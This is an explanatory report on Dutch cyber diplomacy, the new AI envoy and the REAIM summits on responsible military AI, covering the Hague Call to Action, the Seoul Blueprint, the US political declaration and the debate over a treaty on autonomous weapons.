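# The Netherlands' cyber ambassadors and the REAIM summits on military AI

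## The Dutch cyber ambassadors and the AI envoy, 2015 to 2026

Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of international summits on how armed forces should use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first in The Hague in February 2023, and summits in Seoul (2024) and the Spanish city of A Coruña (2026) followed. The Dutch Foreign Ministry works on REAIM with the Ministry of Defence. It also has two roving diplomats whose subjects overlap with REAIM's: an ambassador for cyber affairs, whose post is older than the summits, and a Special Envoy on AI, who started in 2026. There is little evidence that either runs the Dutch side of REAIM, and most of the evidence on the cyber ambassadors suggests that they do not.

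"AI in the military domain" means any military use of AI, from planning supplies and sifting through intelligence to choosing targets. It is a broader category than autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. International humanitarian law limits what the parties to a war may do, especially to civilians, whatever technology they use. A state that endorses a text supports it politically but takes on no legal duty.

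### The post and its three holders

An ambassador-at-large travels to represent a country on one subject, rather than serving in one foreign capital like an ordinary ambassador. Ernst Noorman, the latest known holder of the cyber post, told the podcast Threat Talks in 2025 that he had visited about ten countries so far that year, including Nigeria and India, and was leaving for Tokyo that night. He described much of the job as talking to governments that disagree with the Dutch one. Colleagues posted abroad continue those conversations between his visits. Noorman counted 34 Dutch cyber diplomats around the world, including specialists in New York and Washington and a new one in San Francisco.

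The foreign ministry took up cybersecurity partly because hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that secured Dutch government websites, in 2011. Then in 2015 the Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the cabinet, published a report on the "public core" of the internet. Nathalie Jaarsma, who then led the ministry's team for security and defence policy and later became cyber ambassador, concluded from it that the country would be in deep trouble if anyone hit the internet's backbone on Dutch soil. Cyber had by then also reached the agendas of the UN and NATO, she told Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, in early 2022. Another reason was that the United Kingdom had asked the Netherlands to organise an international cyber conference, Jaarsma recalled in *Ministry of Foreign Affairs confronts the issue of cybersecurity head-on*, a 2023 Dutch government interview.

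In 2015 the ministry set up a cyber taskforce, and the Netherlands hosted the Global Conference on Cyberspace with Uri Rosenthal, a former foreign minister, as its special envoy. The conference led to the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), which helps countries find assistance with cybersecurity, and the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which brought together people from inside and outside government to think about rules for states. Eight years later the Netherlands began taking similar steps on military AI, starting with a conference in The Hague, followed by a global commission of experts and then discussions at the UN.

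Noorman calls himself the third cyber ambassador, which makes Timo Koster the first. Koster had trained as a lawyer, spent nearly three decades in the ministry and served as a director for defence policy on NATO's staff. The EastWest Institute (EWI), a think tank that interviewed him, gives his title as Ambassador-at-large for Security Policy and Cyber. His start date is unclear, but he must have left by 2020, because Lawfare's *Nathalie Jaarsma* dates her term from 2020 to 2023.

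Jaarsma had the same title as Koster. According to her GFCE biography, her term ended in September 2023 and the mandate covered responsible behaviour by states in cyberspace, human rights online, capacity building, and diplomatic responses to cyber threats. She had come from the embassy in Cyprus, and before that had worked in Washington on non-proliferation and arms control, which would have been good preparation for REAIM.

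Noorman appears to have started at the end of that same September. According to the Paris Peace Forum's speaker page *Ernst Noorman*, he had been in the job for a month and a half when he was due to speak at a meeting on 10 November 2023. His title was Ambassador at Large for Cyber Affairs, without the earlier reference to "security policy". He had spent the previous thirteen years as ambassador in Burkina Faso, Suriname, Afghanistan and Colombia.

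Noorman probably still holds the post in December 2026. On 8 May 2026 he spoke in The Hague at Hackers at the Hof, a meeting of security researchers and policymakers, according to the University of Twente's *Cybersecurity needs trust before a crisis* (2026), and no news of a successor has surfaced since. But Jaarsma left after three years, and Noorman reached three years in September, so he may have left too.

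### Cyber diplomacy in practice

Since June 2023 the ambassador has worked under an International Cyber Strategy that runs to 2028. Foreign minister Caspar Veldkamp restated its three aims in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Brief van Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2024), a progress letter to parliament. The government wants to counter cyber threats from states and criminals, strengthen democratic and human-rights principles online, and keep the internet open, free and secure worldwide. Under the second aim, the Netherlands and Canada wrote a declaration on the integrity of online information, which 35 countries have signed. The third aim largely involves a dispute over who runs the internet's underlying infrastructure. Dutch diplomats defend the present "multistakeholder" arrangement, in which companies, engineers and civil society decide alongside governments, against states that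 want to give the UN more control.

The ambassadors have spent much of their time on cyber norms, the non-binding rules of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. States drew up the framework containing them in 2015, and all UN members endorsed it in 2021. The framework starts from the position that existing international law applies online and adds eleven norms, which Noorman sorts into three prohibitions and eight duties. For instance, states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure, and they should help a country that asks for aid during an attack. Jaarsma told Computable that the norms are voluntary but not optional. She singled out due diligence, which she regards as a legal obligation as well as a norm. It requires a government that knows of an attack coming from its territory to do what it can, within its own laws, to stop it.

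All this requires consensus among 193 states, including Russia, China and North Korea. The Dutch team is small. In December 2021, Jaarsma went to New York for the first session of a new UN working group in a delegation of three, joined by one person from the permanent mission. By the time the group agreed its final report in July 2025, Noorman held the post.

Members of parliament for the PVV, a right-wing party, asked the cabinet what a rule is worth if the worst offenders have signed it and carry on. The cabinet's reply appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025), a record of written questions and answers in the lower house. The cabinet conceded that the framework guarantees nobody a safe cyberspace, but argued that the norms provide a basis for sanctions and other diplomatic steps when a state breaks them, because every member state has accepted them. Noorman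 argued that the attacks continue but no one knows what would have happened without the diplomacy, a defence that nobody can check. He had better evidence in China's reactions. Beijing responds every time the Netherlands accuses it of an attack, often by saying that China is the real victim, but it provided nothing when the Dutch invited it to publish the technical details of attacks on China. These reactions show that the accusations bother Beijing, but not that China attacks less, and Noorman did not claim that it does.

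On capacity building, Jaarsma described the GFCE as a kind of marketplace where countries that need help with cybersecurity meet countries that can offer it. In November 2023 the GFCE organised a first world conference on cyber capacity building in Accra, Ghana, with more than 100 officials and experts. Noorman spoke there in place of the foreign minister and argued that countries that digitise without investing in security leave their most vulnerable people more exposed (Noorman, 2023, *Speech by Dutch Ambassador-at-Large for Cyber Affairs H.E. Ernst Noorman*).

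The Women in Cyber Fellowship, which the Netherlands started with a small group of other countries, trains female government officials to take part in the UN's cyber negotiations. Noorman put the number of fellows at about 50, from countries that had not been active in the negotiations before. He said the Netherlands benefits because the fellows understand the Dutch position, though they take their own. He considered such relationships outside the West very important. By his account, Russia tried to block the UN's Global Digital Compact until the last moment of the 2024 talks, and gave way only when the African Union told it to stop. He did not say how much Dutch training had contributed to this.

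Dutch help to Ukraine has been more material. Dutch diplomats helped create the Tallinn Mechanism, through which eleven countries coordinate civilian cyber aid, and the Netherlands has paid for security products and Starlink satellite internet. Noorman credits this kind of support with keeping Ukrainian banks able to pay out salaries during the war. *Nederland versterkt met Oekraïne front tegen Russische cyberaanvallen* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the United States, Poland and companies like Microsoft and Cisco also help. The article covers a new agreement between the Netherlands and Ukraine to exchange threat information, which the director of the National Cyber Security Centre, not the ambassador, signed for the Netherlands in August 2026.

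Several parts of government also respond together to attacks on the Netherlands itself. Jaarsma described a diplomatic response group made up of the Foreign Ministry, the intelligence services, the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security, the police, the Defence Ministry and the prime minister's department. Its members work out what happened and who did it, then decide whether diplomats should act, based on the damage, their confidence about the culprit, and what is likely to influence that particular government. Sometimes a private conversation is enough, which Noorman calls "indoor attribution". At the other end of the range are sanctions, which the EU imposed on a number of Russian cybercriminals in 2024 after the Netherlands had pushed for it to use them more often.

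Public accusations are a middle step and take time. Early in 2024 the Netherlands blamed China for a break-in at the Defence Ministry that involved the COATHANGER malware, and Noorman said the intelligence services had needed a long time to write up the technical detail. Many Asian governments will not accuse a neighbour as large as China. Dutch diplomats suggest that these governments instead show that an attack took place and what harm it did, without naming the culprit. The minister makes the most formal gestures. In July 2026 foreign minister Tom Berendsen announced that the Netherlands had summoned the Russian ambassador over suspected attacks that included the hacking of private security cameras along supply routes to Ukraine, according to NL Times' *Netherlands summons Russian ambassador over Russia's hacking of military supply routes* (2026).

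*Improve the connection*, by the ministry's own evaluation department, IOB, was the first evaluation of the policy. It covers 2015 to 2021, which includes the taskforce, Koster's term and the start of Jaarsma's. IOB praised the ministry's good work and achievements since 2015, but also found challenges and areas for improvement. It noted that cyber threats had grown worldwide over the same period, which made the policy more urgent.

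### The ambassadors on AI, and their part in REAIM

Jaarsma spoke about AI when she handed over the post in 2023. She said that all earlier digital challenges "will seem like child's play compared to AI". She expected it to bring tremendous scientific progress but feared that it could endanger democracy. She did not mention military uses, although her ministry had hosted the first summit devoted to them in The Hague some months earlier.

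Noorman thinks governments have to regulate AI because companies put their commercial interests first. He does not accept that rules kill innovation, since carmakers still innovate even though cars are highly regulated. He expects the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, to follow the path of the EU's privacy law, which large technology companies ended up applying everywhere because separate standards for separate countries were too much trouble. He said foreign governments were already coming to Brussels for advice on the Act. Although his work includes accusing China of hacking, he thinks Beijing has its own reasons to want AI under control because, in his view, it wants a stable society.

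Noorman came closest to military matters when he argued that Europe knows too little about using AI in offensive cyber operations, and that a country needs that knowledge to defend itself. He was interested in a European version of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had run with large technology companies.

The first of the three REAIM summits, in The Hague, took place during Jaarsma's term and the other two during Noorman's, but accounts of the ambassadors' work leave REAIM out. Jaarsma's GFCE biography lists the four fields of her mandate, none of which is military AI. Veldkamp's progress letter of December 2024 covers the year of the Seoul summit, but its passage on Dutch AI diplomacy mentions a UN advisory body and a General Assembly resolution on AI, not REAIM. In its answers to parliament in May 2025, the cabinet said the ministries of Foreign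 Affairs and Defence were closely involved in the coming REAIM summit in Spain, but did not mention the cyber ambassador. Noorman was about to fly to Seoul when he recorded his podcast interview, but that was a year after the summit there.

The public record does not show Jaarsma or Noorman organising a REAIM summit or negotiating its text. Not being mentioned in documents of this kind is only weak evidence that they were not involved, and either ambassador may have attended a summit or briefed a minister for one. *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, published by the Dutch government in July 2026, includes the responsible use of AI, "including in the military domain", among the purposes of Dutch cyber diplomacy. This suggests some involvement, but it describes a field of policy rather than any named person's work.

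### The Special Envoy on AI

In 2026 the ministry appointed the diplomat Harry Verweij as a separate envoy for AI, with the title Ambassador-at-Large for AI, also called Special Envoy on AI. By late April he was in Singapore, meeting officials from its foreign, digital and defence ministries. The Dutch government's *Visit by Ambassador-at-Large for AI, H.E. Harry Verweij* (2026) presents Singapore as a valued partner in REAIM, so the new post has at least a visible connection with the summits. Nathan Ducastel, who was appointed an ambassador in May 2026, has a different job, which is to promote the domestic Netherlands Digitalisation Strategy (Digital Government, *Nathan Ducastel appointed ambassador for NDS*, 2026).

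In an interview for its website, the Dutch government first asked Verweij why AI needs a diplomat. He answered that AI now affects economies, security and relations between countries. Governments are already making strategic decisions about access to the most advanced models, which in his view makes AI a matter of power and dependence more than technology. His task is to carry out the International AI Strategy by strengthening international cooperation, reducing strategic dependencies and working for responsible development and use of AI.

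He did not explain why the cyber ambassador could not have taken this on. A likely reason is the breadth of the work. Much of the AI strategy concerns chips, investment and export markets, which have little to do with hacking or with norms for states, and the cabinet also writes in the strategy that its AI diplomacy needs central coordination. The boundary between the two posts is not sharp, however. Less than two weeks after the Singapore visit, the University of Twente described Noorman as "Cyber and AI Envoy".

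Verweij believes AI's opportunities outweigh its risks, provided governments get the rules right. His list of risks is longer than Jaarsma's and does include war. He said that AI is transforming modern warfare in Ukraine and Iran, and that as systems become more autonomous, they more often behave in unpredictable ways that their developers cannot fully explain. He also said that Europe is unlikely to match American and Chinese investment, so it should think harder about where it is strong, which for the Netherlands means the semiconductor industry around Eindhoven.

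### The International AI Strategy

Berendsen and two fellow ministers, for foreign trade and for the digital economy, sent the strategy to parliament on 3 July 2026. It has three goals. The first is competitiveness, which means more exports, investment and talent for Dutch AI companies, especially in fields like high-tech farming, logistics and chip machinery. The second is sovereignty, by which the cabinet means fewer risky dependencies on suppliers outside Europe and secure access to the most advanced models. The cabinet calls full independence neither feasible nor desirable. The third is the responsible and safe use of AI, and the strategy discusses REAIM under this goal.

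Under the strategy, the Netherlands will keep working on international norms for military AI and sharing good practice through REAIM and the UN, and will coordinate with the EU and NATO where relevant. The cabinet justifies this partly by the security of the Netherlands and its allies, a more pragmatic argument than the appeal to values in the rest of the chapter. It also makes a new commitment to joint research with like-minded countries, defence research institutes and companies into the conditions for developing and using military AI responsibly. The strategy covers autonomous weapons separately because a Dutch diplomat is chairing GGE LAWS, the group of government experts that discusses them under a UN weapons convention, from 2024 to 2026. The strategy does not call for a binding treaty and mentions only that this group is exploring the need for new agreements.

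The cabinet writes that AI is developing faster than states can agree on rules for it, and that the many international forums working on such rules are often fragmented and have too little effect. The Netherlands will therefore concentrate on a limited number of coalitions and UN-style processes, check each initiative for added value and overlap, and press for simplification with EU partners. The Netherlands itself added to these efforts when it started REAIM in 2023 and introduced the first UN resolution on military AI in 2024. The strategy keeps both, and the cabinet does not name any forum it intends to leave.

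The cabinet is more cautious about a Dutch AI safety institute. Several governments have set up such bodies to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, but the cabinet says only that it will explore whether a Dutch one is desirable and feasible, taking into account the institutes that already advise it on AI. In the meantime, it will seek to link up with the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Parliament is to receive a written progress report every two years, which puts the first around mid-2028.

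## From a motion for a treaty to the summit in The Hague, 2019 to 2023

The first REAIM summit began as the government's answer to a parliamentary motion that did not mention AI. In *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s* (Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues, 2019), eight MPs warned the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, on 24 April 2019 about new weapons that were becoming cheaper and easier to make and could kill on an unprecedented scale. They regarded these as potential weapons of mass destruction and noted that existing non-proliferation treaties did not cover them. They wanted the government to work with like-minded countries towards the broadest and most far-reaching treaty possible, or other binding international rules, on producing, deploying, spreading and using such weapons. They also asked it to be "practical and realistic", which gave ministers some discretion.

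### How the treaty became a conference

Ministers reported back to parliament in a series of letters over the next four years. Nathalie Jaarsma, the cyber ambassador for most of that time, does not appear in them.

In October 2020, eighteen months after the motion for a treaty, foreign minister Stef Blok wrote that existing international law was sufficient for the time being, though new technology might raise questions about how to apply it (Rijksoverheid, *Opvolging motie Koopmans c.s. over beheersing van de productie, plaatsing, verspreiding*, 2020). He planned to put those questions to legal experts the following month, at a meeting with the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague. He wanted them to look for gaps in the law and suggest ways to fill them.

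A later foreign minister, Ben Knapen, proposed a conference. In a letter dated 11 October, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2021), he planned it for the end of 2022 and narrowed the subject to the responsible military use of AI, which he called one of the most disruptive technologies. The conference was to produce a concrete step towards international agreements, within existing law. Knapen wanted companies and researchers to attend as well as states, because most AI development is civilian. He also wanted to involve countries outside the like-minded group named in the motion, because he expected agreements with wider support to work better. At the same time, he was anxious to preserve the country's technological edge and a level playing field for Dutch companies. Because he served in a caretaker cabinet, he left the final decision about the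 conference's goals to the next cabinet.

The next cabinet took up the plan after Russia had invaded Ukraine. Ministeries van Buitenlandse Zaken en Defensie's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), from the new foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, and defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, began with the need for well-equipped armed forces before turning to the risks of AI. The ministers moved the conference to early 2023 and now aimed for a "joint international agenda" covering the technology, its military use and the rules that apply to it. They had begun talks with 17 countries about possible political results. They also ruled out decisions on autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which GGE LAWS meets. The conference in The Hague would therefore not negotiate on the weapons that arguably came closest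 to the MPs' original worry.

South Korea first appears in these letters on 26 January 2023, three weeks before the summit. In Ministeries van Buitenlandse Zaken en Defensie's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote that the government had approached South Korea, which was willing to co-host. They gave no reason for the choice. An Asian partner suited Knapen's wish for wider support, although South Korea, as an American ally, was not very different from the usual partners. The ministers hoped to agree on a final declaration and described the summit as a first step in putting the subject on the international agenda.

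From 2021, ministers presented the conference as their way of carrying out the Koopmans motion, although it differed substantially from what the MPs had requested. The MPs had asked for binding rules on weapons of mass destruction, while the government was preparing a non-binding declaration on AI in military operations generally, including data analysis and decision support. That project may well have been sensible. In a later letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the government wrote that it had started an international "dialogue" on military AI at parliament's request.

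### The argument over autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons was a more realistic prospect. Two bodies that advise the government, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV), published a joint report on these weapons on 3 December 2021. They accepted that the Dutch armed forces needed partially autonomous weapons, which are generally faster and more precise and can respond to hypersonic missiles when people would be too slow. But they feared that some states and armed groups would misuse autonomous weapons, and that governments would resort to force more readily once they had them. They recommended banning fully autonomous weapons and regulating partially autonomous ones on the basis of "meaningful human control".

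The cabinet responded on 17 June 2022 in Rijksoverheid's *Kabinetsreactie op het AIV/CAVV advies ‘Autonome wapensystemen’* (2022). It accepted in full the recommendation to seek a ban, a change for the Netherlands, which had long belonged to the group of states that wanted only to clarify existing law. However, the cabinet worried that too wide a definition might cover the Goalkeeper and Patriot air-defence systems, which the Netherlands already relies on, and that a ban with too narrow a definition would change little. It also declined to define meaningful human control, arguing that shooting down a missile over the open sea requires a different degree of control from fighting in a crowded city.

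A single state can block a decision in the CCW, so some governments and campaigners wanted to negotiate elsewhere, as others had done over landmines and cluster munitions. The cabinet's main reservation was that the major military powers had little interest in this, and it doubted that a treaty without them would be effective. It preferred to continue in the CCW, where all the relevant countries were represented.

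MPs debated this position in October, as recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022). Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party and Salima Belhaj of D66, a liberal party in the governing coalition, urged Hoekstra to use the coming summit to work towards a treaty. Belhaj argued that the CCW had already had years to show that it could produce results. Boswijk, of the Christian Democratic CDA, did not oppose a treaty but wanted the Netherlands to act only together with NATO. Valstar, of the conservative-liberal VVD, saw little point in limits that the Netherlands would respect without being able to check whether its adversaries did too.

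Hoekstra partly agreed with each camp. He wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons that violate international law, but thought it would make sense only if nearly every country signed up and states could verify compliance. He offered to look at how the summit might touch on the subject, but warned the MPs that the summit would not come anywhere near solving the problem.

Van Dijk and Hammelburg, of D66, then put forward a motion asking the government to work with like-minded states for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. The House rejected it on 22 December 2022, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Autonome wapens* (2022). The parties in favour ranged from the Socialists, the Greens and D66 to JA21 and Forum for Democracy on the far right. The VVD, which had been Koopmans's party, and Hoekstra's CDA voted against. The 2019 motion still stood, but after this vote MPs could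 less easily complain that ministers were ignoring parliament's wish for a treaty.

### Two days in The Hague

The summit took place at the World Forum conference centre on 15 and 16 February 2023. Hoekstra and Ollongren reported that June that about 2,000 people from more than 100 countries took part, including 80 national delegations (Ministeries van Buitenlandse Zaken en Defensie, *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, 2023). The organisers had posted a figure of 2,500 on Twitter, which Gizmodo repeated, but the lower number is probably right because Hoekstra also gave it during the summit.

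The summit had public panels and, on the second day, a closed meeting of government representatives, many of them ministers, according to *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, an analysis on the American law and security website Just Security. Outside organisations ran most of the public sessions, on subjects that included gender bias, drone swarms and AI in nuclear command. The most discussed topic was how people and machines should work together and how people can stay in control. Companies demonstrated their technology, and master's students played a simulation game about military AI. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, questioned whether "responsible AI" could prevent unethical military uses at all.

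Hoekstra began his opening address, *Speech Minister Hoekstra at the opening of the REAIM Summit* (2023), with three sentences written by ChatGPT, then less than three months old. He hoped the summit would build on the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907, which had laid the groundwork for an international system based on law. He argued that governments still had time because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, had not yet reached the battlefield. The last point was already doubtful, since Ukraine was using facial recognition and AI-assisted targeting against Russia, according to Sterling's Reuters report on the summit, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023).

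On the second day Hoekstra explained to his fellow ministers why he was not proposing a ban. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table* (2023), he recalled that states had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army deployed them. A blinding laser is harmful by design, but he considered AI to be just code, "neither good nor evil", and so thought it needed something very different from traditional arms control. In his closing speech he called this risk management. The argument is fair for AI as a whole, since nobody proposes to ban software that plans supply convoys, but it works less well for autonomous weapons. The laser ban is a binding protocol to the CCW, so states had already outlawed a weapon in advance in the same forum where talks on autonomous weapons were stuck.

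Dutch officials invited China to the summit as a key player in AI, but not Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to VOA's *Nations Discuss Military AI Use* (2023). Ukraine did not attend either.

### The Call to Action

At the end of the summit, Hoekstra announced a joint text, the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action*. The first 16 of its 25 points mostly record what the endorsers recognise or consider important. The other nine contain the call itself, which is addressed to companies and researchers as well as states and uses mild verbs such as "invite", "encourage" and "welcome".

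The endorsers come closest to a firm promise on human responsibility, where they undertake to "work to ensure" that people stay answerable for decisions made with the help of AI. They also stress safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations" of time and capacity. That qualification matters because an officer with a few seconds to check a machine's recommendation may do little more than approve it. The endorsers agree that military personnel should understand the systems they use well enough to foresee the consequences of flaws such as biased data. They also affirm that data should be collected, used, shared and deleted in accordance with the law, and that its quality should be checked from the design phase onwards.

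The call also recognises that an army that adopts AI too slowly may put itself at a military disadvantage, while one that adopts it before enough research and testing may cause harm by accident. The endorsers therefore propose exchanging more lessons about reducing risks. The call invites states to write national strategies for responsible military AI, train people and share good practice. Companies should share theirs too, as far as national security and commercial secrecy allow.

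The text sets no deadlines, requires no reporting, and creates no body to check what endorsers do. It does not mention autonomous weapons or nuclear weapons, although the summit discussed both. It does not define AI or explain what makes its use "responsible", even though Hoekstra had said in his opening speech that countries needed to agree on what AI is before they could set common standards. It refers to international law but does not name international humanitarian law, and it does not ask states to review the legality of new weapons. According to Sterling, academics and human rights experts complained that the statement also failed to address the danger of AI escalating a conflict. The introduction does list unintended escalation among worldwide concerns, but none of the 25 points contains a specific measure against it.

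Endorsing the text therefore required very little. On its page *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories*, the Dutch government says only that the listed countries want to move responsible AI higher on the political agenda and promote initiatives that contribute to this.

### Who endorsed it

The official list, published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023), contains 57 names, including Palestine. Just Security also counted 57. Many news reports gave a higher number, which matches Hoekstra's announcement in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (2023) that more than 60 countries had already endorsed the call. Sterling gave the same figure, and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* later rounded it to about 60. Hoekstra may have had a provisional count, or confused the countries that attended with those that endorsed. By June he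 and Ollongren were writing "more than 50" and referring parliament to the list, so 57 is the better figure.

China, the United States, France and the United Kingdom endorsed the summit's call to action, making Russia the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that did not. Israel, India, Brazil and South Africa took part in the summit but did not endorse the call. Few states outside Europe and Asia endorsed it, with only four from Africa (Morocco, Rwanda, Tunisia and Zimbabwe) and three from Latin America (Chile, Ecuador and El Salvador).

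Austria, Brazil and South Africa favour a ban on autonomous weapons, and Just Security raised the possibility that such states saw the initiative as a risk to that goal. However, Chile had joined Brazil and Mexico in 2021 in proposing elements of future rules on autonomous weapons, and it still endorsed the call, so it evidently saw no conflict between the two.

China gave its endorsement but did not share Washington's outlook. China's representative, Jian Tan, urged governments not to use AI to pursue "absolute military advantage" or dominance over others, and wanted them to work through the UN.

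### The American declaration

On 16 February Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, presented her own country's text at the summit, the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Like the Call to Action, it is not legally binding, but it deals much more directly with what armed forces should do and names international humanitarian law as a standard they must meet.

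Under the declaration's 12 guidelines, states should review the legality of their systems, build in safeguards and make sure the people involved can understand how the systems work. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI in high-consequence uses such as weapons, and people should exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Das (2023) reported in *Modern Warfare* that the guidelines also covered auditing and the safety of nuclear weapons. States that joined would commit to implementing the practices and saying so publicly.

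Just Security described the declaration as more specific and ambitious than the Call to Action, and said it was unclear how the two related, since neither refers to the other. Hoekstra treated them as a single effort and thanked the Americans for having "already responded" to his call. In February, though, the declaration was still a purely American document, and the United States was inviting comments on it. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, put the total at 47 later that month. The Call to Action had more than 47 backers at the outset, including China, and one likely reason is that its terms were less demanding.

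### Voluntary or binding rules

Critics objected to both texts. The Arms Control Association assessed the American one in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023). Human Rights Watch asked what "appropriate" human judgment meant and told Washington to start negotiating binding law, not "tinker with political declarations". Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, thought the summit's statement would let states develop any military AI they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'", and asked where the enforcement mechanism was. The campaign Stop Killer Robots called the commitments weak. A week after the summit, Latin American and Caribbean states meeting in Costa Rica called for a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch described as a stark contrast to the Dutch and American initiatives.

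These objections reflect a worry that a voluntary text could delay a treaty, because military powers that show their good intentions by endorsing it are under less pressure to negotiate one. The United States opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and favoured statements that apply existing law, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law. A clear majority of states in GGE LAWS wanted a binding instrument, but the group could act only by consensus.

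The Dutch government answered that rules will not work unless the states that build the technology help make them. The cabinet had made this argument about autonomous weapons in 2022, and in June 2023 Hoekstra and Ollongren applied it to REAIM. They wrote that effective international regulation would eventually depend on a broad dialogue, which had now begun with the two most important players, the United States and China, taking part. They denied that REAIM competed with GGE LAWS. In the UN, the Netherlands would keep working to ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law and to regulate the others.

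The critics were right that the Call to Action restrains nobody, but it is much less clear that it delayed a treaty. GGE LAWS had failed to agree on one for years before the summit, and American opposition was older than REAIM. The Dutch argument also had a weakness, because the United States and China had endorsed a text that required almost nothing of them, which is poor evidence that either would later accept real limits. A treaty does not always need the great powers from the start, either. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions went ahead without the United States, Russia or China.

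In the June letter, the ministers said their ultimate goal was international agreements on norms for military AI, based on existing law. For the coming year, they planned to hold regional meetings and pay the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, to train officials who could then train others. They also intended to keep talking to the countries that had not endorsed the call. South Korea had already offered to host the next summit, and Hoekstra had announced a global commission of experts to work on the questions left open at the Hague summit.

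## Seoul, the Global Commission and the first UN resolutions, 2023 to 2025

South Korea held the second REAIM summit at a hotel in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands and Singapore as co-hosts. It was about as large as the first. *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korean press report, gives a total of 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank. The programme was similar too. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a ministerial round table, 47 breakout sessions and an exhibition in the lobby where Korean companies could promote their products. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the organisers again did not invite Russia.

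### What the Blueprint for Action added

The summit ended with a 20-point Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024). Like the Call to Action from The Hague, the Blueprint creates no legal duties, but it is more specific about what responsible use involves. It mentions international humanitarian law, which the Hague text did not, and encourages states to develop effective legal reviews. It also lists the uses of AI that may deserve most attention from governments: weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations.

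In The Hague, the endorsers had promised to "work to ensure" that people remain responsible. In Seoul they stated that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". They also agreed to keep "appropriate" human involvement in the development, deployment and use of military AI, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. This goes further than the general "human oversight" of the Hague text. But they did not define "appropriate", a word that Human Rights Watch had criticised in the American declaration.

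The endorsers also want military personnel to be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" a system's outputs. Tracing an output means working out afterwards how the system produced it, which an investigator would need to do after a mistaken strike. This is difficult with many current systems, and the endorsers say only that efforts to improve it must continue.

The Blueprint adds less on data, and its commitment is, if anything, weaker than the one made in The Hague. The endorsers had affirmed there that data should be handled lawfully, while in Seoul they acknowledged a need for "further discussions" on how to govern data, including clear policies for storing, exchanging and deleting it.

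In a new clause on nuclear weapons, the endorsers call it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on their use. The word "informing" matters because a leader who makes the final decision personally may still base it on a false warning from a machine. The same point also covers the risk that AI helps states or terrorist groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

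South Korea's foreign ministry announced 61 endorsing states, four more than the Call to Action has on its official list. The United States was one of them, according to Reuters' *South Korea summit drafts 'blueprint' for AI use in military* (2024). DW reported at the time that China sent a representative but opted out, although it had endorsed the Call to Action. Its reasons are unclear, but the greater detail or the nuclear clause may have deterred it. China's later conduct at the UN showed that it had not turned against international talks on military AI in general.

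### The Global Commission

The Dutch Foreign Ministry launched the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM) at the Hague summit. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, ran the secretariat at the ministry's request, according to HCSS (2026). It is unclear who paid how much. The commission's chair thanked the Dutch and South Korean governments for their support, and institutions including Brookings, the University of Edinburgh's law school and the British Foreign Office supported or took part in its meetings and other activities.

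Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission. Its 17 other members included lawyers, engineers, philosophers and AI researchers, and another 31 experts advised them. Two critics of the Hague summit took part, Stuart Russell as a commissioner and Jessica Dorsey as an adviser.

Most of the commission's work took less than the two years that the government cites. Yun accepted the chair in early 2024 and wrote of sixteen months of deliberations. From July 2024 the commission met in North America, East Asia, Southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe. In early 2025 it invited outsiders to find weaknesses in its draft, and that summer it circulated the text for final objections. It received comments from the Dutch ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence, the defence ministries of Kenya, Singapore and several other countries, and the International Committee of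 the Red Cross (ICRC). The Dutch government had also founded the commission, and two of its ministers wrote a foreword. The commissioners nevertheless took sole responsibility for the conclusions, and they went further than the Blueprint on nuclear weapons.

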